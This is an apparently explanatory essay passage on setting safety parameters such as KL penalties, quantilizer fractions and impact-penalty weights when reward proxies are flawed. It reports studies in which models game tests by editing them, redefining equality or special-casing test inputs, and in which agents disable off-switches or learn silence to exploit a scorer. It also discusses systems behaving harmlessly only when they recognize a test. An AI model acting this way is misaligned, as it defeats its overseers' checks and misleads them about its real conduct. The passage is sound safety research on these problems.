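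The 100 rankings in the table came from the simulator's true scores. When a person ranked the pairs instead, the result depended on who did the ranking. The researcher whose labels had trained the scorer tended to agree with it, including on its mistakes, so the planner relied on the scorer too heavily and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner searched very little and succeeded every time. Part of the problem was that both researchers called about 70 percent of the pairs ties, which left only the easy cases. Correcting for ties restored the first researcher's result to ten out of ten. Even so, an evaluator that shares the proxy's mistakes can't be used to determine how far to trust the proxy.

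Another approach tries to do without the extra judgments. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward as uncertain and subtract a penalty where several reward models disagree. Earlier methods tuned the size of that penalty by hand. Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent who can make the rewards worse but has to pay a KL penalty for doing so. For bell-shaped uncertainty, the worst case is

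average reward − variance / 2β

If β is also the KL coefficient, it controls both kinds of caution. At β = 0.1, a response with an average reward of 1 and a variance of 0.1 counts as 0.5. Lowering β loosens the KL restraint and also increases pessimism about uncertain rewards.

This shortens the regress by one step, but the designer must still choose β. Hahami and colleagues add that using the same β for both purposes is a simplification, and that a designer may want to scale one relative to the other, which would again mean choosing a second number. The variance also has to reflect the real errors. In the robot experiments, disagreement among scorers trained on the same labels understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because the scorers made the same mistakes.

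### When a program can check the answers

According to premise 3, designers with a good enough evaluator would not need the restraint. Some developers of reasoning models came to this view of the KL penalty in 2025. They were training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set the penalty's coefficient to zero, and give almost exactly the reason premise 3 predicts. They write that, in training on human preferences, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which its reward model is accurate. A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution doesn't become less accurate when the text changes. Dropping the penalty also saved the memory and computation needed to run the base policy alongside the new one, and they thought it might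 improve performance.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also leaves out the penalty but gives a different reason. A model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so a penalty for moving makes little sense. *UloRL* (2025) copied this choice. Dropping the penalty because it obstructs the intended change doesn't by itself imply trust in the evaluator, but the DAPO team had taken care to make their evaluator trustworthy. They used a rule instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to exploitation, and they rewrote their problems to have whole-number answers, which a program can read without mistakes.

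Performance was a further reason. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.001 and 0.04 and found the smaller one slightly better on three of four measures. During training at 0.04, the model also wrote long, often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps.

A coefficient of zero is therefore weak evidence that designers trust their evaluator. Gao and colleagues used zero in most of their experiments while documenting the damage. Other restraints can also remain when the coefficient is zero. DAPO still limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word or word fragment, which slows the model's drift but doesn't cap the total.

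*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) continued the practice, using a coefficient of zero in its experiments. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also omitted the penalty when training a model to check mathematical proofs, even though the reward came from another language model, which graded each check on a four-level scale. The reasoning about fixed rules doesn't extend to that case, because a language model acting as judge can be wrong about unfamiliar text, much like the reward models for which developers introduced the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs.

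Fixed rules have weaknesses too. A program that checks whether two whole numbers are equal is hard to fool. Software tests are easier to fool, because they run a program on only a few inputs and don't check how it produces the results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models exploit this weakness. It alters the tests in two sets of programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one task, the tests required the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. A model could pass the altered tests only by violating its instructions, so every pass counted as an exploit.

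GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks in a set that involved fixing bugs in large programs, and 2.9 percent in a set of short, self-contained problems. The prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. Some models edited the tests despite explicit instructions not to. Others redefined what "equal" meant in the program so that every comparison succeeded, or wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

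Zhong and colleagues show that a test suite can be reliable on honest programs and fail badly on programs written to satisfy it. Training on a flawed score can widen this gap, as it did in Çağatan and Zhao's grid games. The rates Zhong and colleagues report don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work, because the tasks were designed so that no honest program could pass. They also didn't train any models, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty in training would have prevented the exploits.

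Some countermeasures restricted the model's access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from using the other tricks. Hiding the tests cut exploits to nearly zero, though the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Other countermeasures changed the instructions instead. On versions of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 92 to 1 percent on the short problems. The option to stop and ask for human help cut it from 54 to 9 percent on the large programs, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A separate language model that checked transcripts for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the large programs. The model can't aim at hidden tests, so they remain useful for judging finished work, which makes them a fairly clean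 example of the reply to premise 2.

### Wearing out an evaluator

An evaluator reserved for calibration becomes unreliable if designers keep reusing it. The estimate that 1,200 runs per setting are enough to choose among ten settings assumes that designers list all ten before seeing any scores. In practice, designers look at the results, adjust something and test again. Each round passes information about the evaluator's particular errors into the next set of candidates.

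This can add up quickly, for example when 100 models answer each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a test by flipping a coin.

1. Each model scores close to 50 percent, typically within 1.6 points.
2. Keep the answers of the models that scored above 50 percent, and reverse the answers of those that scored below.
3. Combine all 100 by majority vote.

The combination scores about 60 percent on the test and 50 percent on any new questions. Picking the best of the 100 models would have given a test score of about 54 percent. Both methods use only 100 scores, but using them to build a new candidate inflated the test score more than twice as much as using them to choose an existing one. Designers can protect an evaluator by fixing the list of settings in advance, or by saving some judgments for a final check that has no influence on the candidates. However, a fixed list may miss the best setting,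 and the saved judgments can't be used in the search.

The obvious remedy is to collect fresh judgments on the system's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curves that retraining the reward model k times along the way would add b · d · log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same each time. But Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that fresh data can also mislead. They consider tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in the right format, and an evaluator that checks only one of them.

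Suppose designers audit a format checker by measuring how often it ranks a fully successful output above a failed one. At first, many outputs fail because of their format, and the checker does well. As the system learns the format, nearly all remaining failures have the right format but wrong answers, which the checker cannot detect. If q is the share of failures with the right format, even a perfect checker scores only 1 − q/2. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training, and the checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. It was still 99.5 percent accurate on outputs that had the wrong format.

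A designer who trusts the audit will retrain a working evaluator and may make it worse. In an experiment on electrocardiograms, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a checker on the improved system's outputs, and the checker became worse at recognizing failures that the system no longer produced. More rule-breaking outputs then got through. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this. The result matters for calibration because a strict setting makes failures scarce, so an evaluator retrained only on outputs produced under that setting may no longer recognize the failures a looser setting would let through.

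### Systems that recognize a test

Choosing a setting by its test results also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Some of the exploits in *ImpossibleBench* broke this assumption on a small scale. The models wrote code that checked for the exact test inputs, returned the expected answers for those and did something else for all others. A model that can tell when it is being tested could likewise change its own behavior during tests.

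If a system recognizes a share t of tests and behaves harmlessly in those, the measured rate of harm is (1 − t) times the real rate. If t were the same at every setting, the tests would still rank the settings correctly. But t may depend on the setting, since a looser restraint gives a system more room to develop and use the ability to recognize tests. Suppose a strict setting causes harm in 2 percent of cases and the system never recognizes a test, while a loose setting causes harm in 10 percent and the system recognizes nine tests in ten. The measured rates are then 2 percent for the strict setting and 1 percent for the loose one, so the designers choose the setting that is five times as harmful.

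In this situation the evaluator fails as a guide to the setting for the same reason it would fail as an objective, so the difference between the two uses no longer answers premise 2. More test runs don't help, because they measure the wrong rate more precisely. The designers need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behavior under test, such as records of real use or tests that the system can't distinguish from real use.

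## Setting the parameter from the base policy's record

A base policy often has a record, because people or an older system have done the job for years and someone can count how often it went wrong. A new system can't distort that count by behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Several methods set a conservatism parameter from such a record. They challenge premise 1, because designers who use them don't have to judge how much harm the new system would do at each setting.

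### The quantilizer bound

Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's expected cost takes three steps to derive:

1. The quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, so its probability of choosing any action a is at most base(a)/q.
2. Let c(a) be the harm the action does that the proxy leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality.
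3. Adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base policy / q

Designers who know the base policy's expected cost and the highest expected cost they will accept can solve this for q. If these are 0.001 and 0.05, q can be as small as 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, so the system may draw from the top 2 percent of actions.

The evaluator judges only familiar behaviour and supplies a single average. Nobody has to run the quantilizer, predict what it would do, or know which actions are harmful. Premise 2 fails here too, because a system cannot use the number 0.001 as an objective to maximize. The designers still have to choose the tolerance, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

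The bound also limits indirect dangers. An agent that settles for a good enough outcome might build a maximizer to do the job for it, but MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if building one would be very unusual under its base policy. If the base policy builds a maximizer in one action in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 does so in at most one action in 20,000.

Designers can even choose q without a tolerance if they can express hidden costs in the same units as the proxy. In the version of Taylor's guarantee given by Carey (2019) in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, the true value is at least the average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus the base policy's expected cost divided by q. Suppose the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its expected cost is again 0.001.

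| Quantile q | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | **0.955** |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The guarantee is best near q = 0.045. The real optimum may be different, since the guarantee assumes the hidden costs fall on exactly the actions the proxy scores highest.

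### What the average leaves out

The bound holds for the base policy's true expected cost, which includes disasters too rare to appear in the record. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with a cost of 1,000 once in a million actions. That adds 0.001 to the true average, but a record of 10,000 actions has a 99 percent chance of containing no disaster. If the minor mishaps in the record average 0.00001 and the designers tolerate an expected cost of 0.05, they will conclude that q can be as small as 0.0002. The bound then permits an expected cost of about 5, which is 100 times their tolerance. As with harmless test runs, a record of n actions without a disaster can only show that the disaster rate is below about 3/n.

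Harm can also come from many actions that are each ordinary. Selling a small block of shares does not harm the market, but an agent that sells 1,000 blocks in an hour might start a crash, and a record of single sales would contain no sign of that risk. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. The factor of 1/q can compound with every choice, as the factor of four did for the robot that chose again at each of 150 steps.

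Designers can avoid this by treating a whole day of trading as one action. The bound then covers anything that goes wrong within a day, but at q = 0.02 the agent's trading is limited to what the base policy does on the best 2% of its days. For a firm that makes thousands of trades a day, the record also shrinks to about 250 actions a year.

Finally, the bound requires that hidden costs are never negative, meaning the proxy never underrates an action. Otherwise hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base policy's average, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones. Carey extended the guarantee to hidden benefits of at most c per action, which adds c(1 − q)/q to the largest possible loss. In the example with q = 0.02, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.01 per action raises that loss from 0.05 to 0.54.

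Carey also worked out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the proxy misses, when all the designers know is that the base policy's average hidden loss is small:

| Hidden harms | Hidden benefits | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | Limited | Quantilizer |
| Limited | Any size | Maximizer or copy of the base policy |
| Any size | Any size | Copy of the base policy |

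In the last case, any departure from the base policy makes some actions more likely and others less likely. The actions made more likely could do enormous harm and the others enormous good, and the base policy's average would still look fine because the two offset each other. Before relying on a quantilizer, a designer therefore needs to know that the proxy doesn't greatly underrate anything, which requires knowing something about the true objective.

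Carey's experiments fit the theory only loosely. He trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01. The guarantee didn't apply to that task, and on a pinball game where it did, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey suggests that errors may have arisen because the quantilizers learned from a sample of the players' behaviour and only approximated the top fraction of it.

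### Conformal policy control

The quantilizer bound uses one average from the record and assumes the worst about everything else. A designer who also knows which recorded actions did harm can often allow more. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, begin with a safe policy, a log of its actions with the harmful ones marked, and an optimized policy that nobody has tried. The conservatism parameter is a cap that limits how far the new policy can favour any action relative to the safe one:

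new(a) ∝ min(optimized(a), cap · safe(a))

A tiny cap reproduces the safe policy, and a huge one reproduces the optimized policy. The designers state the average rate of harm they will accept, and the method finds the cap:

1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Reweight the log to match the new policy. If the new policy would take an action five times as often as the safe one, count each logged instance five times.
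3. Add one imaginary harmful action with the largest weight, as a margin for error.
4. If the weighted rate of harm is within the tolerance, raise the cap and repeat. If not, return to the last cap that passed.

Suppose the log contains 900 routine actions, all harmless, and 100 bold ones, ten of which did harm. The safe policy's rate of harm is 1 percent. The optimized policy is bold 90 percent of the time, so its estimated rate is 9 percent. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the method stops at a cap of about 0.84, where the new policy is bold 46 percent of the time. If the ten harmful actions had all been routine, the method would not have constrained the optimized policy. The quantilizer bound would have been the same in both cases, because the safe policy's average rate of harm is 1 percent in each.

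The order of the search matters. If designers estimated the risk at every cap and took the loosest that looked safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk the log happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues instead require every smaller cap to pass as well. They proved that the new policy's average harm is then at most

tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) · ε

Here B is the largest possible harm from one action, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap if one logged action were different. With B = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069. The proof assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

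In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design, where some sequences are impossible to make. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon impossible. The method limited this rate, and with tolerances above 60 percent the search found slightly better sequences than without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Such a high tolerance made sense because a failed proposal in this task only wastes an attempt.

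The method needs a safe policy whose true rate of harm is already within the tolerance. It also assumes that the situations the system meets don't change. It controls only the average rate of harm, so harm may be concentrated in a few kinds of situation. Someone must have marked the harmful actions in the log, but nobody has to judge the optimized policy's behaviour. Prinster and colleagues stress that people can state an acceptable rate of harm directly but would have to learn the effect of a penalty weight by trial and error.

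The log must also contain enough examples of the actions the new policy will take. If the safe policy took a bold action only once in 1,000 actions, a new policy that took bold actions half the time would give that single action a weight of 500. The imaginary harmful action would get the same weight, so the estimate would exceed any reasonable tolerance. The method then stays close to the safe policy, which is the right response to a lack of evidence but makes the system less useful.

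### A temperature the planner can check

Bakshi and Bose derived a rule for the temperature of their robot planners, which controls how strongly a planner favours the plans its learned scorer rates highly. The rule uses two quantities. The distance s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. It is zero if all plans count equally, and √(N/k − 1) if the planner spreads its weight over the best k of N plans. The error spread σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's mistakes across those plans. They proved that

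true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · s

where the gain is relative to weighting all plans equally. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best 64 of 256 plans have an average score of about 1.27 and a distance of 1.73, so the guaranteed gain is 1.27 − 0.87 = 0.40. The single best plan has a score of about 2.8, but its distance is 16, so all the planner can guarantee is that it loses no more than about 5.2.

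The best guarantee comes from weighting each plan by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, at the temperature where

temperature × s = σ

The planner can calculate s from its weights, so it can check whether it has reached the right temperature without running any plan. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

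The rule requires a known upper limit on σ for the plans the planner is considering. A mistake that raises every score equally doesn't matter because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but the errors that do matter are hard to estimate from the scorer's accuracy elsewhere. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true σ from the simulator, the rule did no worse than equal weighting at any of the 2,042 states they checked. In practice they estimated σ from the 100 ranked pairs, so they again needed an evaluator, which might share the scorer's mistakes. The result replaces the problem of finding the right temperature with that of measuring the scorer's error, which is easier but still requires some knowledge of the true objective. The guarantee also covers only the choice among plans at each step, not a whole run.

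### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

If harm has never occurred, a log has no harmful actions to reweight. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* handles this case with an agent that plans for the worst of its plausible world models. The safety proof depends on having, for each kind of disaster, a model that matches the real world exactly until the disaster happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can count against this model more than against the true one. If the agent's threshold is high enough to keep this model among the plausible ones, any plan that causes the disaster has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan, or defers to its mentor if every plan has a value of zero.

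The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the disaster is at most

(1 − threshold) / (initial weight of the disaster model)

A designer who accepts a 1 percent chance, and whose agent initially gives the disaster model a weight of one in a million, needs a threshold of 0.99999999. A stricter tolerance requires a higher threshold, which adds models to the list and lowers the agent's worst-case estimates. The agent then defers to the mentor more often, because it also defers when a plausible guess about the mentor's policy implies clearly more reward than its own worst-case plan.

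Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring eventually falls to zero and that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. They couldn't say how long either would take. The threshold doesn't measure how closely the agent copies the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time at any threshold.

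The initial weight of the disaster model depends on how the real world works and how complicated the disaster is to describe, so designers don't know it. They can raise the weight of the true world model by letting the mentor act for a long time first, but the disaster model's weight stays a fixed, unknown fraction of the true model's. Designers therefore can't convert a stated tolerance directly into a threshold. The mentor also has to be safe, because the proof doesn't rule out disasters the mentor causes while making decisions for the agent.

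### When the base policy is an imitation

Language models are usually trained with a KL penalty relative to a model that imitates people, not relative to the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this can make the restraint much weaker than it looks. If an engineer would never wipe a customer's database, an imitation trained on the engineer's work might still give that action a probability of one in 1,000, because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. The imitation is still very close to the engineer by the measure used to train it. A new policy that always wipes the database has a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the imitation, but an infinite one from the engineer.

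Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. It applies when something happens for the first time:

1. Take any explanation of how the trusted people behave. Another explanation is that they behave that way until some new event, and then start maximizing the proxy.
2. If the second explanation takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator initially gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
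3. Both explanations make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can change that ratio.
4. After the event, an agent can maximize the proxy almost perfectly, and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

Δ is small if the event and the proxy are simple to describe. If Δ were 30 bits, a total KL budget of about 21 (in the natural-log units used earlier) would let the agent maximize the proxy for the rest of its existence. More training data helps only by using up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this process is extraordinarily slow.

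The same kind of hypothesis makes the pessimistic agent safe. That agent avoids causing new events because it can't rule out that the world would turn terrible after one. But when the imitator can't rule out that people would start behaving differently after a new event, the KL penalty allows the agent to behave differently too.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With the limit set at 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scorer rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After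 that, more silence was expected, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

With a budget of 10, the agent did the same thing less consistently. A divergence of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the agent's in 85 percent of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89 percent at a budget of 20. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per token does not reliably prevent it.

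The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, behavior is simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence earned a high reward but was simple for another reason. The theorem also describes an imitator that nobody could build. Still, the theorem gives a reason to distrust a KL coefficient that worked in familiar situations, because the failure it describes depends on something new happening.

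Switching to a different distance measure isn't an easy fix. Total variation distance, for example, limits how much the total probability of any set of outcomes can change. With a limit of 1 percent, a policy could give a catastrophic plan a 1 percent probability even if the base policy is perfectly safe and would never choose it. A KL penalty at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the base policy would never take it.

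Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator instead, though no practical version of it exists. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and another gives both 50, the imitator uses 50 and 30 percent and asks for help the remaining 20 percent of the time. If the imitator keeps the correct model, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. But the designers have to decide how plausible a model must be for the imitator to keep it, and the safe cutoff depends on the correct model's initial weight, which they don't know.

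Quantilizers have the same weakness if their base policy is an imitation. The bound is then a multiple of the harm the imitation causes, not of the harm in the human record. If the imitation wipes a database once in 1,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 could do so once in 20 actions, even though the engineer never has.

### What it takes to certify a base policy

These methods remove the need to predict or test the harm an untried policy would do, which is the part of premise 1 that makes the objection strongest. They instead require knowing how much harm a familiar policy does, often to a very high standard. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 and a tolerance of one disaster per million actions needs a base policy with at most one disaster per 50 million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 150 million actions without a disaster, whereas testing the quantilizer itself would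 take only about 3 million.

The larger number may still be easier to get. A bank that processes a million payments a day has records of 150 million after five months. Reading those records endangers nobody, whereas testing the new system risks the disaster it is meant to avoid. A newly trained imitation has no such history, so its designers would have to run it in a safe setting, where the new situations in which it differs most from the people it copies may never arise.

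Even a good certificate applies only to the policy whose record it is based on. If designers use each new system as the base policy for the next and rely on the bound alone, a base cost of 0.001 could grow to 0.05 after one generation and 2.5 after two. They can prevent this by building a fresh record for each system before using it as a base. No such record exists for a job that nobody has ever done safely, so the objection still applies there in full.

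## How coarse the setting can be

If a wide range of settings would be both safe and useful, designers only need to choose a setting somewhere in that range, and don't have to measure the harm at each one. How far this answers premise 1 depends on how wide the range is and whether designers can know that before they start.

### Loosening until something useful happens

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to find such a range, which is to start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reduce it gradually until the AI makes progress on its task. Designers can use the task score to recognize progress, and they don't have to recognize harm. Turner and colleagues suggested the same approach for their gridworld agents, to reduce the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

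Armstrong and Levinstein did not think the procedure especially safe, because designers who don't know the right weight also don't know how fast they can approach it. They might take a million steps through settings at which the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip every safe setting and land on a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that tuning with a fixed step size may always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour, and that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

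The agent with three plans shows when this happens. It switches from one plan to another with a higher impact when λ falls below

extra proxy utility / extra impact

The useful plan is worth 0.6 more than doing nothing and has 1 more unit of impact, so the agent prefers it once λ is below 0.6. The catastrophe is worth 0.4 more than the useful plan and has 9 more units of impact, so the agent prefers the catastrophe once λ is below 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Now suppose the impact measure gives the catastrophe a lower number and nothing else changes.

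| Impact of the catastrophe | Agent chooses the useful plan when λ is | Width of the range | Result of halving λ from 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | between 0.044 and 0.6 | 13.5-fold | Useful plan at 0.35 |
| 2 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.5-fold | Catastrophe at 0.35 |
| 1.5 | never | none | Catastrophe at 0.35 |

Halving takes λ from 1.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.35. In the middle row, the agent does nothing at 0.7 and causes the catastrophe at 0.35, although any setting between 0.4 and 0.6 would have worked. In the last row, as λ falls, the catastrophe starts to beat inaction at about 0.67, before the useful plan does. In both cases the task score jumps from 0 to 1, so a designer who watches only that score will think the search succeeded.

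Smaller steps help in the middle row. If the designers cut λ by 10 percent at a time, the ninth cut brings it to 0.54, where the agent does something useful and they stop. Such small steps are practical when runs require few resources, since about 130 cuts reduce λ by a factor of a million. But no step is small enough for the last row, and designers who have so far seen only inaction can't tell which row describes their case.

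A hard cap on impact would work even in the last row, where a cap of 1.2 would let the agent carry out the useful plan but not the catastrophe. In the first row, however, the workable caps run from 1 to just under 10, which is narrower than the 13.5-fold range of workable weights. In this example, the range of weights is wider than the range of caps only if the catastrophe has more than three times the impact of the useful plan.

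### A guarantee from four numbers

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, proved that designers can put a lower limit on the width of the range without listing the plans. Proxy utility has to run from 0 to 1, and the designers need four numbers:

- the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan
- the largest impact of any satisfactory plan, ignoring plans that have a better alternative with no more impact
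- the proxy utility of the best satisfactory plan
- the proxy utility of the worst satisfactory plan

The difference between the last two is the utility spread. If doing nothing has no impact, the argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophic plan scores at most 1 − λ × (smallest catastrophic impact). If λ is above 1 / (smallest catastrophic impact), that score is negative and doing nothing is better.
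2. The best satisfactory plan beats any unsatisfactory plan by at least the utility spread, before penalties. Its own penalty is at most λ × (largest satisfactory impact). If λ is below spread / (largest satisfactory impact), it still wins.
3. At any λ between those two values, the agent therefore does a satisfactory job without causing a catastrophe.

The ratio of the upper value to the lower one is

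(smallest catastrophic impact / largest satisfactory impact) × utility spread

The gap between the setting at which useful plans appear and the setting at which catastrophic ones do is the buffer. TurnTrout calls a set of plans α-buffered if the first setting is at least 1 + α times as strict as the second. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan and the spread is 0.3, the range is 10 × 0.3 = 3-fold, which is a 2-buffer. Halving λ from a stricter setting can't jump over a range that wide, and TurnTrout thinks even a 2-buffer is probably more than anyone needs. A refined formula also uses the utility of the worst satisfactory plan. If that is 0.4, the range widens to 4.5-fold, a 3.5-buffer. (The post says 4.5, but its own formula gives 3.5.)

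The simple formula gives a cautious estimate of the range of settings that work. If any plan better than doing nothing counts as satisfactory for the three-plan agent, the formula guarantees a 6-fold range when the catastrophe has an impact of 10, where the true range is 13.5-fold. At an impact of 2, it guarantees a 1.2-fold range, where the true range is 1.5-fold. At an impact of 1.5, it correctly guarantees no range.

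The limit on utility serves the same purpose as the cap on task reward that Armstrong and Levinstein called for. Without it, a plan could have so much utility that it would outweigh any reasonable penalty, as in one commenter's example of a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

A buffer is also only a ratio, so designers can't use it to find the range. A team that starts at λ = 1 could already be below the range, depending on the units of impact. TurnTrout suggests starting from something plainly harmless. The designers set 1/λ, which works like an allowance for impact, to the impact of making one paperclip, then raise it in steps of that size.

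### Whether the impact ratio brings the circularity back

One of the four numbers is about catastrophes, so the circularity objection can be raised again. The claim that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of a satisfactory one covers plans nobody has thought of. Designers can't establish it by listing disasters and measuring them, because each disaster they add can lower the minimum impact but never raise it. They have to argue from how the measure works, for instance that any route to disaster involves gaining power and that the measure registers gains in power.

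This is still a much weaker judgment than premise 2 requires. The designers only need a lower limit, so they don't have to say which plans are catastrophic or how much the proxy overrates them. The number also can't replace the restraint. If every catastrophe has an impact above 10, a system could avoid all plans above 10, but that rule is itself a restraint, and it gives the system no reason to prefer one plan below 10 to another. TurnTrout concedes that the reasoning about the ratio will be informal, but considers it to be about the right thing, unlike a vague confidence that the penalty is probably severe enough.

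The theorem moves most of the difficulty from the weight to the measure, about which Hubinger and Filan had already raised doubts. The objection still stands for anyone who shares those doubts, though a rough choice of weight is enough if one already trusts the measure.

The ratio also depends on the job. A system that makes paperclips can do its work with very little impact, but one that manages an economy can't, so the impact it needs is relatively closer to that of the same catastrophes.

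The range of usable settings may also shrink as the system gets better at prediction. Ordinary activity eventually changes the weather, as Filan noted, and Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that can foresee such changes will count them as impact. Suppose this adds 20 units to both active plans in the three-plan example, so the useful plan has an impact of 21 and the catastrophe 30. The catastrophe now beats inaction at settings below about 0.033, while the useful plan beats inaction only below 0.029, so the 13.5-fold range disappears. The plans are the same, but the agent now foresees more irrelevant detail. Making the agent worse at prediction would restore the range, but Lindner and colleagues reject that because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

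### What happens when researchers vary the weight

Experiments with impact penalties give some idea of how wide the range is in practice. Turner and colleagues used a default penalty weight, λ, of 0.67 in their gridworlds. For a simple version of their agent, no single value of λ suited every level. In one level, the agent could reach its goal only by first disabling its off-switch, and it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But with λ that high, it never went to the goal in any level. A version with a better measure of impact, which compared outcomes nine steps ahead, passed all five levels at 0.67.

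In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a cruder penalty in a more complicated world. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns earn it nothing, and damage to them counts as a side effect. The penalty was λ for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the game. Some levels had spawners, which keep producing new living cells at random.

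Each entry in the table gives the share of the task completed, followed by the side effects on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible damage.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 48%, 0.35 | 48%, 0.33 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 |
| Create, with spawners | 48%, 0.27 | 39%, 0.22 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 |
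| Remove, with spawners | 76%, 0.28 | 70%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 |

Without spawners, the trade-off is gradual, and a designer who aims for λ = 1 but sets the penalty too loose by a factor of two loses only some safety. With spawners, the agent already loses a large part of its performance at λ = 1, and the penalty itself causes damage. In the removal task at λ = 0.5, disruption of the randomly growing yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because the agent kept destroying new growth to restore the starting position.

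A third kind of task only required the agent to find the exit. At λ = 0.1, a tenth of the best weight for the other tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 64 percent to 6.7 percent and side effects did not decrease, so even this weight was too strict. The agent had no memory and navigated poorly anyway, which may have made it unusually sensitive to the weight.

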